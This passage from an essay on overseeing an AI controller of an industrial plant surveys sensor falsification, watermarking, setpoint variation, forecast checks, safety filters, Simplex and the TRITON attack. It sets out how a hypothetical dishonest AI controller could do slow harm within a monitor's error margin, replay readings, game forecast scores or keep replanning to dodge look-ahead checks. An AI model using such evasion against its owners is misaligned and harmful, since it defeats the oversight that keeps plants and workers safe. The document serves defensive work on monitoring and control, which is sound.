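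Urbina and colleagues used attacks that maximise the deviation at each step, but another strategy might do more damage over a longer period. Their attacks on real equipment and recorded data lasted between about 4 and 40 minutes, while sabotage may take weeks. The measure also leaves out some variables, such as wear.

### Honest sensors and falsified ones

If the sensor readings are genuine, an attacker who manipulates commands can choose the valve position but not the pressure reading that follows. Urbina and colleagues point out that he must therefore predict how the plant will react, including to disturbances he doesn't control, such as customers suddenly using more electricity. An attacker who falsifies a sensor can instead pick a reading that won't trigger the alarm.

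The plant's own controller may also counteract the attack. In one simulation of a power grid, the attacker altered a control signal to push the frequency away from 60 hertz. With a basic controller, which corrects in proportion to the present error, the attacker could keep it there. A controller with *integral action*, which keeps increasing its correction for as long as an error remains, eventually brought the frequency back. The temporary deviation could still be large, and a sudden deviation of more than half a hertz can permanently damage generators. Integral action also doesn't help if the setpoint itself is harmful, because the controller will bring the plant to that setpoint.

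Even with accurate sensor readings, a monitor can miss some changes, mainly those that no sensor measures, such as corrosion, and those small enough to pass for noise. Falsified readings can hide any change. According to Urbina and colleagues, an attacker who controls all the sensors and actuators can drive the plant to any unsafe state while the detector receives exactly the readings it expects. Stuxnet came close to this when it replayed normal readings during its attacks.

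This difference affects how an AI controller should be connected. If the monitor reads the sensors directly, the controller can mislead it only by changing what the plant does. But if the readings pass through software that the AI system can change, even a complete and plausible history may be no evidence of what happened in the plant.

### Sensors outside the controller's reach

An independent sensor sends its readings to the monitor over a connection that the controller can't alter. The sensor can be as simple as a mechanical pressure gauge that a worker reads once a shift, which would expose a replayed recording if the real pressure had changed.

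Which sensor to add depends on what might be hidden. A second thermometer next to the first can expose a falsified temperature, but detecting corrosion requires measuring the metal's thickness. If two sensors share a cable, a power supply or a calibration tool, someone who gains access to the shared part may be able to falsify both.

Owners can also keep some sensors secret from the controller. A controller that doesn't know about a vibration sensor on a pump has no reason to keep the vibration normal while wearing the pump out. But the controller may find out about the sensor, which may appear in maintenance records, purchase orders and old diagrams that an AI system helping to run the plant has good reasons to read. A sensor that the controller knows about but can't falsify is still useful, so owners should make sensors independent of the controller even if they also keep them secret.

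### Test signals

*Watermarking* means adding a small random signal to the plant's commands and checking whether its effect appears in the readings. If it doesn't, the readings may be a recording.

Suppose a monitor randomly raises or lowers a heater's power by one unit, and each unit changes the next temperature reading by 0.1 degrees. The plant model predicts 60.1 degrees after an increase and 59.9 after a decrease. Readings from an untampered sensor match these predictions apart from noise, so the residual (the reading minus the prediction) is unrelated to the random power changes. A replayed recording averages 60.0 in both cases, so the residual tends to be −0.1 after an increase and +0.1 after a decrease.

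If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.2 degrees, the monitor can't reliably distinguish the recording from a sensor reporting true readings using a single residual. So it multiplies each residual by the matching test signal, +1 or −1, and averages the results. After 100 readings, the average should be about −0.1 for the recording and about 0 for a sensor reporting true readings, with a standard error of 0.02. A test signal half as large would disturb production less but require four times as many readings.

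*Dynamic Watermarking* (2016) presents a general procedure for tracing such signals around the control loop. *A Survey of Cybersecurity of Digital Manufacturing* (2020) explains that, if a plant is stable even without control, the procedure guarantees that attackers can't worsen the control's long-run performance without being detected, whatever false sensor readings they send. The guarantee covers only detection, so the operators still have to decide how to respond.

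This seems to contradict another theorem by Pasqualetti and colleagues, which shows that test signals can't expose an otherwise undetectable attack. In a linear plant, the response to the test signal adds to the response to everything else, so a manipulation that leaves no trace without the signal also leaves none with it.

The two results are compatible because they assume different attackers. An attacker who controls only the sensors of a stable plant can meet the undetectability condition only by adding a false component that dies away like an ordinary disturbance. To do lasting harm undetected, the attacker must also manipulate the plant, whereas watermarking assumes that the actuators have not been compromised. A replayed recording doesn't meet the condition, so test signals can expose it. They might have exposed Stuxnet's recordings if something outside the malware's control had sent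 the signals and checked the response.

Porter, Joshi and colleagues (2018) compared watermarking with three detectors that use only the residuals, including a cumulative sum test, in *Simulation and Real-World Evaluation of Attack Detection Schemes*. They used simulations and a wheeled robot that followed a path. Watermarking consistently detected attacks that the others could not, including false readings whose residuals had the same statistical distribution as normal ones. The robot followed its path as well with watermarking as without it.

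However, by a measure similar to Urbina's, an attacker who stayed below the threshold could disturb the robot's position estimate about as much with watermarking as with the other detectors. Watermarking's advantage is that it recognises particular kinds of falsification. Its theoretical guarantee also requires infinitely many readings, so Porter and colleagues used a sliding window of recent ones and set the threshold by experiment.

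False alarms are another difficulty. *Dynamic Watermarking for General LTI Systems* (Hespanhol, Porter and colleagues, 2017) simulated self-driving vehicles and found that badly designed watermark tests can't distinguish wind from a sensor attack. The paper's own test can, because it includes a model of the wind. A chemical plant has many more disturbances to model, and its equipment often behaves nonlinearly. The paper left such plants for later research.

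### Varying the setpoints

Researchers at the University of Warwick and two other British universities developed a version that doesn't need a plant model. Their method, described in *Revealing Ongoing Sensor Attacks in Industrial Control System via Setpoint Modification* (Dai, He and colleagues, 2024), adds small random changes to the setpoints instead of the actuator commands. A plant usually holds its setpoints constant, so a detector has little data for learning how the readings follow them. Once the setpoints vary, machine-learning software can learn the relation from normal operation and detect when the readings depart from it.

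They tested the method on the Tennessee Eastman process, the simulated chemical plant that Aoudi and colleagues also used. Every hour, they changed the reactor level setpoint by a random amount about as large as the sensor's normal variation. They then simulated nine attacks on the level sensor. The table gives the results for one of the five detectors they tried. A score of 50 is no better than chance, and 100 means that every moment of an attack looked more suspicious than every normal moment.

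| Attack on the level sensor | Score, constant setpoint | Score, varied setpoint | Hours to detect, constant | Hours to detect, varied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked readings | 92.5 | 93.1 | 3.6 | 3.7 |
| Replayed readings | 87.1 | 98.5 | 5.7 | 1.4 |
| Invented readings | 95.2 | 99.6 | 2.6 | 0.6 |

The method helped most against replayed readings, as one would expect, because an old recording follows the old setpoints. It hardly helped against blocked readings.

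The results were much weaker when the attacker could choose any of seven sensors. Dai and colleagues varied all seven related setpoints at once, by smaller amounts, and simulated 15 attacks. The average detection score rose only from 62.9 to 68.9. Detection improved for 11 attacks and got worse for four, and three attacks still scored below 50. Varying several setpoints may make the plant's normal behaviour harder to learn, which could explain some of the declines.

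Varying the reactor's level setpoint barely affected production. Average output stayed at 22.89 cubic metres an hour, and its standard deviation rose from 0.11 to 0.12. Running costs rose from $113.92 to $113.94 an hour. Dai and colleagues call this an increase of 2.42%, but it is about 0.02%. They don't give costs for varying all seven setpoints, or say how much extra wear the changes cause in valves and pumps. Some setpoints are too important to safety or quality to vary, and the method lets engineers leave those out.

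Dai and colleagues assume that the controllers and actuators are honest and that the attacker doesn't know the random changes. An AI controller that chose the setpoints would know those changes. The owners could have a separate device add the changes after the AI system has sent its setpoints, and connect the sensors directly to the monitor. The test would then show whether the readings were genuine, but it wouldn't distinguish harmful setpoints from safe ones.

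## What if the controller knows the plant better than its monitor does?

An AI controller may know a plant so well that it can do harm in steps too small to distinguish from errors in the monitor's plant model. The monitor is like a taxi passenger in an unfamiliar city who can follow the route on a map but doesn't know the traffic as well as the driver does, and so can't tell whether a detour avoids a jam or runs up the fare.

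The strongest results on undetectable attacks assume that the monitor has an exact model of the plant. Real monitors use simpler models. *Information-Theoretic Digital Twins for Stealthy Attack Detection in Industrial Control Systems* (2026) describes a linear *digital twin* for water systems that behave nonlinearly. A digital twin is a plant model that continually receives readings from the real plant. This one was fitted to past data without attacks, and it uses each new reading to correct its estimate of the plant's state. An AI controller trained on years of operating data could have learned details that such a model leaves out, for example that a pump delivers less on hot afternoons or that a flow meter reads high when the liquid is cold.

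A human supervisor may be at an even greater disadvantage. In *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems*, Lademann, Vincent and colleagues (2026) discuss a learned controller that ran a research factory's heating network. They warn that even a controller that performs well may run a plant quite differently from the fixed rules its operators are used to. An operator who sees an unfamiliar pattern can't easily tell whether it is saving gas or wearing out a generator.

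### Harm within the margin of error

A monitor has to tolerate some difference between its predictions and the sensor readings, called the residual, or it would raise constant false alarms. In *A Secure Control Framework for Resource-Limited Adversaries*, Teixeira, Shames and colleagues (2012) set the alarm threshold by adding the residual expected in normal operation, including the effect of model errors, to an extra allowance that keeps false alarms rare. In practice, engineers may tune the threshold by hand, as in *Data-Driven Supervision of a Thermal-Hydraulic Process Towards a Physics-Based Digital Twin* (2026), where they based it partly on the precision of the sensors. A less accurate model needs a higher threshold, which lets an attacker do more harm without raising an alarm.

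In an invented example, a vessel contains a reactive ingredient that no sensor measures. The monitor estimates the amount by adding what flows in and subtracting what flows out and what the reaction should have used up. The amount is normally 20 percentage points below the unsafe level, and the estimate can drift from the true amount by up to 0.5 points an hour. If the controller has learned which conditions make the estimate too low, it can keep the plant in those conditions so that the true amount rises by 0.5 points an hour while the estimate stays the same. The vessel becomes unsafe after 20 / 0.5 = 40 hours, and nothing in the estimate would trigger the monitor's alarm.

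With a model accurate to 0.1 points an hour, the same 20-point change takes 200 hours, or just over eight days. A better model gives the owners more time, but they still need to check the vessel independently, for example by taking a sample to a laboratory. With the model accurate to 0.5 points an hour, they must take the sample well before the 40 hours are up. If the previous sample's result may have been 2 points too low, and the operators need 4 hours to get a new result and act on it, the next sample is due after (20 − 2) / 0.5 − 4 = 32 hours.

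This calculation assumes that all the errors go in the same direction. If each hour's error were random, with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, most of the errors would cancel out, and the total after 40 hours would typically be about 3 points. But an error that seems random to the monitor's designers may be predictable to a controller that knows more. Such a controller could add extra ingredient only in the hours when the balance is about to undercount, so the errors it exploited would add up instead of canceling out.

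Real plants have quantities like this. Lademann and colleagues say that nobody can accurately determine how much heat the factory's storage tanks hold, because the temperature varies with height and each tank has only three temperature sensors. They add that most industrial sites have fewer sensors than this factory.

### Do learned controllers really know more?

According to *DNA* (2026), a paper on modelling industrial plants, models learned from data often predict more accurately than models built from physical laws, but they are not widely used where safety is critical because they are hard to interpret. *Physics-Informed Neural Network Digital Twin for Dynamic Tray-Wise Modeling of Distillation Columns* (2026) reports that most digital twins of chemical processes are still based on physical laws. A plant could therefore end up with a learned controller and a less accurate monitor that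 engineers chose because they could understand it.

*Hybrid Modeling, Sim-to-Real Reinforcement Learning, and Large Language Model Driven Control* (Rasheed, Ravik and San, 2025) compares several models of the same small greenhouse. The physical model assumed that the air was perfectly mixed and that no heat escaped through the walls. A neural network trained on about 53 hours of measurements was highly precise but needed more computing power. The best all-round choice was a hybrid, which added a learned correction to the physical equation to account for whatever the equation left out.

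Learned models are less reliable outside the conditions they were trained on. According to the distillation paper, they aren't guaranteed to obey the laws of thermodynamics there. This limits a saboteur too, because a plant's records contain few examples of the unsafe region. A controller's model may predict accurately how a vessel behaves between 60 and 80 degrees but poorly how it behaves at 120. The greenhouse experiment doesn't settle how serious this problem is. Rasheed and colleagues tested models trained at up to 29.7 degrees on warmer conditions, but two of the three tests went less than one degree above that maximum.

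Many learned controllers are also trained in a simulator, so they inherit its errors. Lademann and colleagues report that, even after calibration with real data, their factory simulator's two-day totals were off by 6% for electricity and 5% for gas. The controller trained in it ran stably on the real heating network but performed well below its results in simulation. If the monitor used the same simulator, such a controller would start with no advantage over it.

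Training on the real machine can give a controller an advantage. *Contraction Metric Based Safe Reinforcement Learning Force Control for a Hydraulic Actuator* (2026) compares two versions of a learned controller, one trained on the actuator and the other only in a model of it. The version trained on the actuator made errors 12% to 14% smaller on three of the four test signals and slightly larger on the fourth. The difference is modest and comes from a single machine.

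The gap between what the controller knows and what the monitor knows may widen as the plant ages. *Reinforcement Learning in High-Energy Physics* (2026) describes how particle accelerators drift because of temperature changes, radiation damage and settling, while their simulators stay the same. A controller that keeps learning from operating data can follow these changes, unlike a monitor with a fixed model. *BALLAST* (2026) proposes a defence that uses a digital twin to judge safety. In simulation, when the twin's pumps were 10% less efficient than the plant's, tracking error rose by 85%, but there was only one safety violation in 50 runs. The twin needed retraining when the mismatch exceeded about 15%.

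Owners may not notice in time that the monitor's model is out of date, because its prediction errors may grow only after the plant has changed, as *Integrating Machine Learning and Uncertainty Quantification for Real-Time Decision-Making in Digital Twins* (2026) points out.

None of these studies compares a controller's knowledge of a plant with its monitor's. Apparently no one has published a measurement of how well a large language model can predict a plant's behaviour after years of access to its data, either. The size of the gap in a real plant is therefore unknown, and the monitor could even know more than the controller.

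### Ranking attackers by what they know

Teixeira and colleagues classify attackers by how much they already know about the plant, its controller and its detector, by which readings and commands they can see, and by which of these they can change or block. The table shows where five kinds of attack fall on these three scales.

| Attack | Knowledge needed | Must see live data? | What the attacker changes |
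|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking messages | None | No | Availability of readings or commands |
| Replaying old readings | None for the replay itself | Yes | Readings, often alongside physical tampering |
| Adding a constant error | Long-run response of the plant and detector | No | Readings, commands or both |
| Commands whose visible effects cancel out | Exact model of the plant | No | Commands |
| Fully covert control | Exact model of plant, controller and detector | Yes | Readings and commands |

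They staged the first four on a laboratory plant with four water tanks and only two level sensors. The constant error, introduced slowly, made a tank overflow after about two and a half minutes without setting off the alarm, but the attacker had to falsify a sensor as well as a command. The attack with cancelling effects emptied a tank in about 25 seconds without falsifying any sensor, because the attacker chose commands that hardly changed the measured levels. The alarm sounded only after the tank was empty, when a pump reached its limit and the effects stopped cancelling.

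Knowledge of the plant can therefore partly replace access to its sensors. This matters for an AI controller because its owners can keep it from altering readings but can't easily stop it from learning how the plant works. Such a controller would rank high on the first two scales and have authority over the commands.

Unlike the attackers in these experiments, an AI controller sends its commands openly, so a monitor with a good model of the plant could work out that a tank was running dry. The monitor might miss this if its model is poor, so an accurate model is especially important when the controller itself is under suspicion.

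### Learning the plant takes time

An intruder usually has to learn about the plant after breaking in. Khojasteh, Khina and colleagues (2018), in *Learning-based Attacks in Cyber-Physical Systems*, calculate how much he needs to learn. In their simplest case the plant has one variable:

xₖ₊₁ = a xₖ + uₖ + wₖ

The attacker can see the state x and the command u, but doesn't know the number a. He watches for L steps and estimates it as â. He then takes over the plant and sends the controller false readings that he generates with his estimate. The detector checks whether the residuals vary as much as they normally do. In the long run, the attacker's mistake adds

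(â − a)² / β

to their variance, where 1/β is the average square of the false readings. If the detector tolerates a change of δ in the variance, the attack stays hidden only when the error in â is smaller than √(δβ).

Khojasteh and colleagues prove that an attacker who uses a standard estimation method stays hidden with a probability of at least

1 − 2 / (1 + δβ)^(L/2)

With the values from one of the paper's examples, δ = 0.1 and β = 1.1, watching for 58 steps is enough for a 90% chance. This is fast, but the plant has only one unknown number, far fewer than a real plant, and the detector is very lenient. It would accept an estimate that was wrong by 0.33, although the true value in that example lies between −0.9 and 0.9.

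In this theory, the attacker only watches while he learns, so the learning leaves no trace in the plant's readings. He is detected when he acts before he has learned enough. Larger errors in the attacker's model likewise made detection more likely in 10,201 simulations of attacks on a water treatment plant (Mattos, Schmidt and colleagues, 2025, *Design and Detection of Covert Man-in-the-Middle Cyberattacks on Water Treatment Plants*).

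Watching a plant with several variables may not be enough to learn how it behaves. Khojasteh and colleagues point out that some commands never reveal the plant's full behaviour. If a vessel has stayed at 60 degrees for a year, its records contain little information about how it behaves at 80. Anyone who wants to know has to guess or test it, and a test leaves a record in the command log.

Defenders can also add a random signal to the commands to make the plant harder to learn. In simulations this lowered the attacker's success rate, but Khojasteh and colleagues warn that strong noise can sometimes speed up learning by making the plant's response easier to see.

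Khojasteh and colleagues assume that the defender knows the plant perfectly and the attacker doesn't, because the defender has had much longer to study it. An AI controller may know the plant better than the defender does. Unlike an intruder, it has legitimate access to years of data, and learning the plant is part of its job. Even its experiments may look like ordinary tuning. Owners can still require approval for any trial outside the usual operating range, and ask what the controller needs to find out there.

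### What the owners can do

The owners have the same data as the controller, so they can train a monitor on it too. If both models are equally accurate, the controller's advantage largely disappears. But a learned monitor is harder for engineers to check, and it may be wrong under the same conditions as the controller, since neither was trained on data from outside the plant's normal range. Like a detector retrained on recent data, it may also treat the controller's harmful behavior as normal. A hybrid like the one Rasheed and colleagues tested seems a reasonable compromise, because engineers can inspect the physical part and limit the size of the learned correction. The owners should also build and run it on computers the controller can't change, since the fast16 malware showed that someone can tamper with simulation software.

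Some checks need little or no modelling. *BALLAST* includes one that doesn't use the digital twin. It compares how fast a measured quantity is changing with how fast it should change given the nominal rates of the pumps and valves. This check was unaffected when the researchers made the twin inaccurate, but the simulated plant's pumps had no wear. In a real plant with worn pumps, the nominal rates would be wrong too.

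Independent sensors hinder even an informed attacker. When Teixeira and colleagues replayed old readings from one of their two sensors, the other still gave accurate readings. The attack stayed hidden only because the attacker knew the pipe layout and took water from a tank that affected just the falsified sensor. A third sensor on that tank would probably have exposed the attack.

Plant design can limit what a knowledgeable controller can do. Teixeira and colleagues note that oversized pumps make the attack with cancelling effects more dangerous, because it can run for longer before a pump reaches its limit. The ingredient in the invented vessel would also be less of a worry if the supply tank never held enough of it to reach the unsafe amount, because the controller couldn't get around that limit however well it knew the plant.

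Du and Chan's survey *Large Language Models in the Loop* (2026) recommends that a language model only adjust goals and constraints every few seconds or minutes, while a conventional controller with proven stability handles the fast physical behaviour. This would prevent many sudden accidents and give the monitor a short list of changes to examine. It would do less to prevent slow harm, because the language model would still choose the goals.

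Operators can also take over. Mattos and colleagues reviewed 30 publicly reported attacks on water facilities and found that none had contaminated the supply, largely because the staff could switch to manual control. But operators switch when they notice something abnormal, and slow harm within the margin of error doesn't look abnormal.

### Asking for a forecast with each command

If the controller knows the plant better than the monitor does, its owners can make it share some of that knowledge by requiring it to submit, with each command, a forecast of what the plant will do next. The monitor would use the forecast for a look-ahead check before releasing the command, and later compare the forecast with what happened. The taxi passenger can do the same by asking the driver for an arrival time before agreeing to a detour.

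Some controllers already make such forecasts. Rasheed and colleagues describe *model predictive control*, in which the controller uses a plant model to plan a series of commands, carries out the first one, and then plans again from the latest readings. Each plan includes a forecast of the plant's course, so the owners would only need to record it. Controllers trained by trial and error often make no explicit forecast. A separate model would have to supply one, and it might not reflect how the controller chooses its commands.

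Scoring the controller's forecasts is simple in principle. For each future reading, the controller could give a range that it expects to be right 90% of the time. Out of 1,000 ranges, about 900 should contain the actual reading. The owners also need to reward narrow ranges, since a forecast of 0 to 500 degrees would always be right but useless.

Forecasts would be most useful for quantities that only an inspection can measure. In the invented vessel, suppose the controller forecasts that the amount of ingredient will stay constant, but a sample after 32 hours finds it 16 points higher. The monitor's model can be wrong by 0.5 points an hour, so it allows for an error of 16 points over that time. But if the controller's forecasts have usually been accurate to within 0.1 points an hour, this one should have been wrong by no more than about 3 points. The more accurate the controller's record,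 the harder it is to explain the result as an honest mistake. The owners could take samples at times the controller can't predict, so that it can't prepare for them.

A controller might respond by forecasting badly from the start, so that later errors would not stand out. The owners could compare its forecasts with those of another model trained on the same data, and let it keep its authority only if its forecasts are accurate.

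A bad score doesn't show what went wrong, though. As *Reusing Model Validation Methods for the Continuous Validation of Digital Twins* (2025) explains, engineers validating a model attribute a mismatch with the plant to the model, while engineers looking for faults attribute it to the plant. A missed forecast could mean a dishonest controller, an outdated model or a leaking valve, so someone has to investigate to find out which.

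A good forecasting score doesn't prove good intentions either. The hypothetical vessel described earlier became unsafe when it was both too hot and too full. A controller could bring it to 82 degrees and a level of 72%, correctly forecasting every temperature and level along the way, and earn a perfect score while making the vessel unsafe. Forecasts prevent this only if the monitor knows which combinations are dangerous. They would not help if the controller was cracking the metal and nobody had asked for a forecast of the metal's condition.

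Like any look-ahead check, the forecast may also end too soon to show slow damage. Constant replanning causes a similar problem. A controller might always plan to raise a vessel's temperature now and lower it in an hour. Each plan ends safely, but the controller carries out only the first step before replanning, so the temperature keeps rising. The forecast for the next few minutes is accurate every time, so a monitor that scored only those minutes would miss the pattern. To catch it, the monitor would also have to record how often the controller lowered the temperature when it had planned to.

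No published test of such a scheme seems to have used a controller that was trying to deceive its monitor. Until one does, owners can't know how much harm a controller could do while keeping a good score, so they still have to inspect the vessel within its 32 hours.

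## Can dangerous sequences be blocked without first being recognised?

Dangerous sequences can be blocked without first being recognised if engineers know which plant states are dangerous and can measure how close the plant is to them. A safeguard can then block any command that would make a dangerous state unavoidable and allow all others, without identifying where the sequence is leading or determining whether the sender intends harm.

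A *safety filter* applies the same rule to a plant. It sits between the controller and the equipment and alters or blocks any command that could make the unsafe region unavoidable. *From Refusal to Recovery* (2025), which adapts the idea to generative AI, describes a filter as having a monitor that checks each proposed action, a fallback policy that can bring the system back to safety, and a rule for when the fallback takes over. The filter applies the same test to commands from an intruder, a dishonest AI controller or a tired operator, so it doesn't have to distinguish sabotage from accident.

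### States with a way back

A plant can be outside the unsafe region and still have no way of avoiding it. Suppose a reactor's temperature must not exceed 90 degrees. It is now 80 and rising by 4 degrees a minute, and full cooling reduces that rate by 1 degree a minute every minute. If the operators start full cooling now, the temperature rises by 4, 3, 2 and 1 degrees over the next four minutes and stops at 90. If it were rising from 80 by 5 degrees a minute instead, it would reach 95 even if they started full cooling immediately.

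A filter therefore has to keep the plant among its *recoverable states*, from which some series of commands can keep it out of the unsafe region indefinitely. Engineers can find these states by the same repeated elimination that Vlahakis and colleagues used, except that a state now stays in the set if some command can keep the plant safe:

S₀ = all states outside the unsafe region

Sᵢ₊₁ = the states in Sᵢ from which at least one command is sure to keep the plant in Sᵢ for another step

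The states left at the end are the recoverable ones. "Sure" here means despite any disturbance the plant model allows. In the invented reactor, a state with temperature T, rising by r degrees a minute, is recoverable if T + r(r + 1)/2 is at most 90.

### The barrier condition

Many filters use a number h that measures the plant's margin to the unsafe region. It is positive when the plant is safe and zero at the edge. The filter releases a command only if it satisfies the *discrete barrier condition*:

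h(next) ≥ (1 − γ) h(now)

The constant γ (gamma), between 0 and 1, is the largest share of the remaining margin that one command may use. If h starts positive and every command meets the condition with γ below 1, h stays positive, because each command leaves part of the margin.

For the invented vessel that becomes unsafe when it is too hot and too full, the margin is h = 1.5 − T/100 − L/100. It starts at 0.40, and each pair of commands reduces it by 0.04. With γ = 0.2, the filter makes these decisions:

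| Pair of commands | Margin now | Lowest margin allowed next | Margin after the pair | Filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.320 | 0.36 | Pass |
| 5 | 0.24 | 0.192 | 0.20 | Pass |
| 6 | 0.20 | 0.160 | 0.16 | Pass, at the limit |
| 7 | 0.16 | 0.128 | 0.12 | Block |

The filter blocks the seventh pair, while the margin is still 0.16. Without the filter, the vessel would have become unsafe at the eleventh pair. The filter keeps no record of the first six pairs and has no list of dangerous sequences. It would stop the vessel from crossing the line regardless of the order in which the controller raised the two setpoints.

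Many filters replace a forbidden command with the nearest permitted one instead of rejecting it. Here the filter could raise each setpoint by 1.6 units instead of 2, and by 1.28 the next time. After ten reduced steps the margin would still be positive, at about 0.017.

The filter also allows the start-up and production conditions that narrower ranges would forbid, because those conditions leave margins of 0.15 and 0.10. The controller can reach both by changing one setpoint at a time in steps of 2 units.

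Engineers have to choose γ. With γ = 1 the filter would block nothing before the eleventh pair, and with γ = 0.1 it would block the second. In *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions*, Wabersich, Berkel and colleagues (2025) propose a filter for industrial systems with a similar adjustment, because many existing designs act only at the boundary. Acting earlier interferes more with production, but it leaves a margin for slow valves and small errors in the model.

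The condition works only if h is chosen well. For the reactor, 90 − T would be a poor choice, because it is still 10 when the temperature is 80 and rising too fast to stop. The correct margin, 90 − T − r(r + 1)/2, is −5 in that state. Every state with a positive margin must also have an available command that satisfies the condition, so a filter can't protect a reactor whose cooling is too weak. *Safe-SDL* (2026), which proposes barrier conditions for automated laboratories, notes that the controls need enough influence over the dangerous variables.

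### Searching for a way back

Nobody can write down a formula like this for most real plants, so a *predictive safety filter* uses simulation instead. The filter checks whether a proposed command leaves a feasible backup plan that ends in a set of safe states, according to *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI in physical systems. If it can't find one, it can discard the command and carry out the backup plan it found a moment earlier.

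A safety filter helps against a controller that keeps planning to cool the vessel in an hour but always replans before the cooling starts. The filter lets the temperature rise only while the vessel can still be returned to a safe temperature, and it can carry out the cooling itself.

A filter that looks further ahead can find more ways back to safety, but it takes longer to run. *Shield-Loco* (2026) tested a predictive filter on a four-legged robot walking among obstacles. With the longer of two planning horizons, the filter interfered less with the robot's intended steps but needed about 400 milliseconds per cycle instead of about 200. All the runs succeeded. A 400-millisecond cycle would easily be fast enough for a chemical vessel that takes minutes to warm up, but it might be too slow for a fast machine.

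*Reachability analysis* does most of the calculation in advance. For each state, it computes a *value*, V, which is the smallest margin the plant would ever have under the best possible commands and the worst disturbances the model allows. If V is positive, the right commands can keep the plant within its limits despite those disturbances. For the reactor at 80 degrees, V is 0 when the temperature is rising by 4 degrees a minute and −5 when it is rising by 5.

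Storing V for every state soon becomes impossible as variables are added. With 100 grid points per variable, two variables need 10,000 values and eight need 10 quadrillion. A neural network can approximate V instead, but the filter may then accept some dangerous states.

### A driver who tried to leave the track

*Context-Conditioned Hamilton–Jacobi Reachability for Adaptive Safety Filtering* (Sahin, Yazoglu and colleagues, 2026) tested such an approximation on a full-size electric car. The filter had to keep the car's centre of gravity inside a corridor 6.8 metres wide around an oval track, and the researchers told a professional driver to drive out of the corridor.

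For each of the driver's commands, the filter predicted where 129 combinations of steering and drive would take the car. It chose the combination closest to the driver's command among those that met a barrier condition on V. If none met the condition, a recovery controller took over.

The driver never left the corridor, although he reached 20.8 metres per second (75 km/h) and accelerations close to 1 g. The filter changed 84.1% of his commands while the car was moving. It changed 99% of them when V was near zero and 15% when V was in its highest tenth. Near the boundary, it often steered the opposite way from the driver.

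This is good evidence that a filter can contain someone who has legitimate access to the controls and openly wants to cause harm. A plant with an untrustworthy AI controller would be in a similar situation. But the filter's model of the car was fairly accurate. The tyres' friction coefficient was about 0.92, and on the track Sahin and colleagues tested the filter only with assumed values between 0.80 and 1.00.

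In their simulations, the filter kept the car in the corridor when the assumed friction was wrong by up to about 0.10. The car left the corridor in 43% of trials when the assumed friction was 0.20 too high, and in 40% when it was 0.20 too low. Assuming too little friction is also dangerous because commands suited to a slippery road can send a car with good grip off the track. Engineers therefore can't make this filter safe just by assuming low friction.

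The assumed friction needs as much protection as the steering. With a true friction of 0.72 and an assumed value of 0.92, the car left the corridor in 73% of trials. Anyone who can change the assumed value can weaken the filter without sending an unusual steering command. In a plant, changing γ, the plant model or the definition of h can weaken the filter in the same way, so an AI controller should not be able to change any of them.

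### Handing control to a simpler controller

The *Simplex* arrangement replaces the controller instead of correcting its commands. It pairs an unverified high-performance controller with a simple backup that engineers can verify (*Synergistic Simplex*, 2026). A monitor hands control to the backup when the plant gets close to the unsafe region. Plant owners can use a controller they don't fully understand because safety depends on the monitor and the backup.

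The monitor has to switch while this backup can still recover the plant. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) points out that the switching rule is limited by how well engineers can describe the states from which recovery is possible. The paper recommends Simplex for computers with little capacity, because reachability calculations need a lot of computing power and safety filters can make commands switch rapidly back and forth.

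*The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025) describes two working examples. In the first, a neural network balanced an upright pendulum on a rotating arm. Every 2 milliseconds, a monitor calculated an index that was 0 when the pendulum was perfectly balanced and 1 at the edge of the region from which a backup controller could certainly recover it. When a push sent the index past 1, the backup took over. The network regained control only when the index fell to 0.1, which prevented control from constantly switching back and forth.

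Strictly speaking, the monitor should have tested the predicted next state, because one very bad command could carry the pendulum beyond recovery before the next check. Nesti and colleagues omitted this test because their estimate of the recoverable region was cautious and the problem never occurred in their experiments. The omission would be harder to defend if the controller might be searching for such a command.

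The second example was a small rover driving down a corridor. A monitor reduced the rover's speed limit as it approached an obstacle and finally stopped the rover. The researchers checked the braking distances at the rover's top speed of about 3 metres per second. They also simulated an attack that doubled the neural network's speed commands. The monitor slowed the rover near the walls, and the rover finished the course without an emergency stop. The researchers acknowledge that the attack was crude, and it tested only speed.

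The rover's monitor and backup ran on the same circuit board as the neural network, but in a separate virtual machine without internet access. *BlueBox*, a design described in *Systemization of Knowledge* (2025), goes further by putting the trusted controller on isolated hardware. The backup also needs a different design, because a second copy of the same AI model could share the first one's mistakes or unwanted goals.

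### Safety instrumented systems and TRITON

Many hazardous plants already have a separate safety instrumented system that works on a similar principle. As Cisco explains, it monitors process values and raises alarms or acts when they drift outside their limits. It doesn't examine the controller's commands, so it responds the same way to sabotage, a software error or a jammed valve.

The safety system must be independent of the controller. If they share a thermometer or a valve, one false reading or one jam can make both fail.

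How well a trip works also depends on what it measures. On the invented vessel, separate trips for high temperature and high level would have the same weakness as separate range checks. A high-pressure trip would be better, because pressure rises when the contents run out of room to expand, whatever combination of temperature and level caused it.

In 2017, attackers used malware called TRITON to target a refinery's safety systems. Its purpose was to prevent those systems from functioning, according to The Record. Fortune (2022) reports that US prosecutors charged Evgeny Gladkikh, a programmer at a Russian defence ministry institute, with using TRITON to hack the refinery between May and September 2017. The indictment doesn't name the refinery, but Hart Energy reports that the British government placed it in Saudi Arabia.

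The attempt failed. The U.S. Department of Justice says the malware caused a fault that led the safety systems to shut the refinery down twice. *TRITON Actor TTP Profile, Custom Attack Tools, Detections, and ATT&CK Mapping* (Miller, Brubaker and colleagues, 2019) also describes the shutdown as inadvertent.

According to Tripwire, the intruder had already reached the ordinary control system and could have stopped the plant from there. Because he went on to the safety controllers, the security company FireEye inferred that he wanted to cause as much damage as possible. The inference is plausible, since he didn't need the safety controllers just to halt production.

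Disabling a safety system doesn't damage anything immediately. The refinery would have kept running normally until a dangerous condition arose, whether by accident or through later commands to the control system. In Slowik's reading, the attackers in Kyiv in 2016 similarly tried to disable protective relays before the operators restored the power.

The safety controllers failed safely, because a fault in them stopped the plant. But malware that did not cause this fault might have left the refinery unprotected without anyone noticing. The safety system was separate from the control system, yet an intruder in one could reach the other. An AI controller may need to read a safety system's status, but it should not be able to change the safety system's program or limits or switch on a maintenance bypass.

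### When stopping is dangerous

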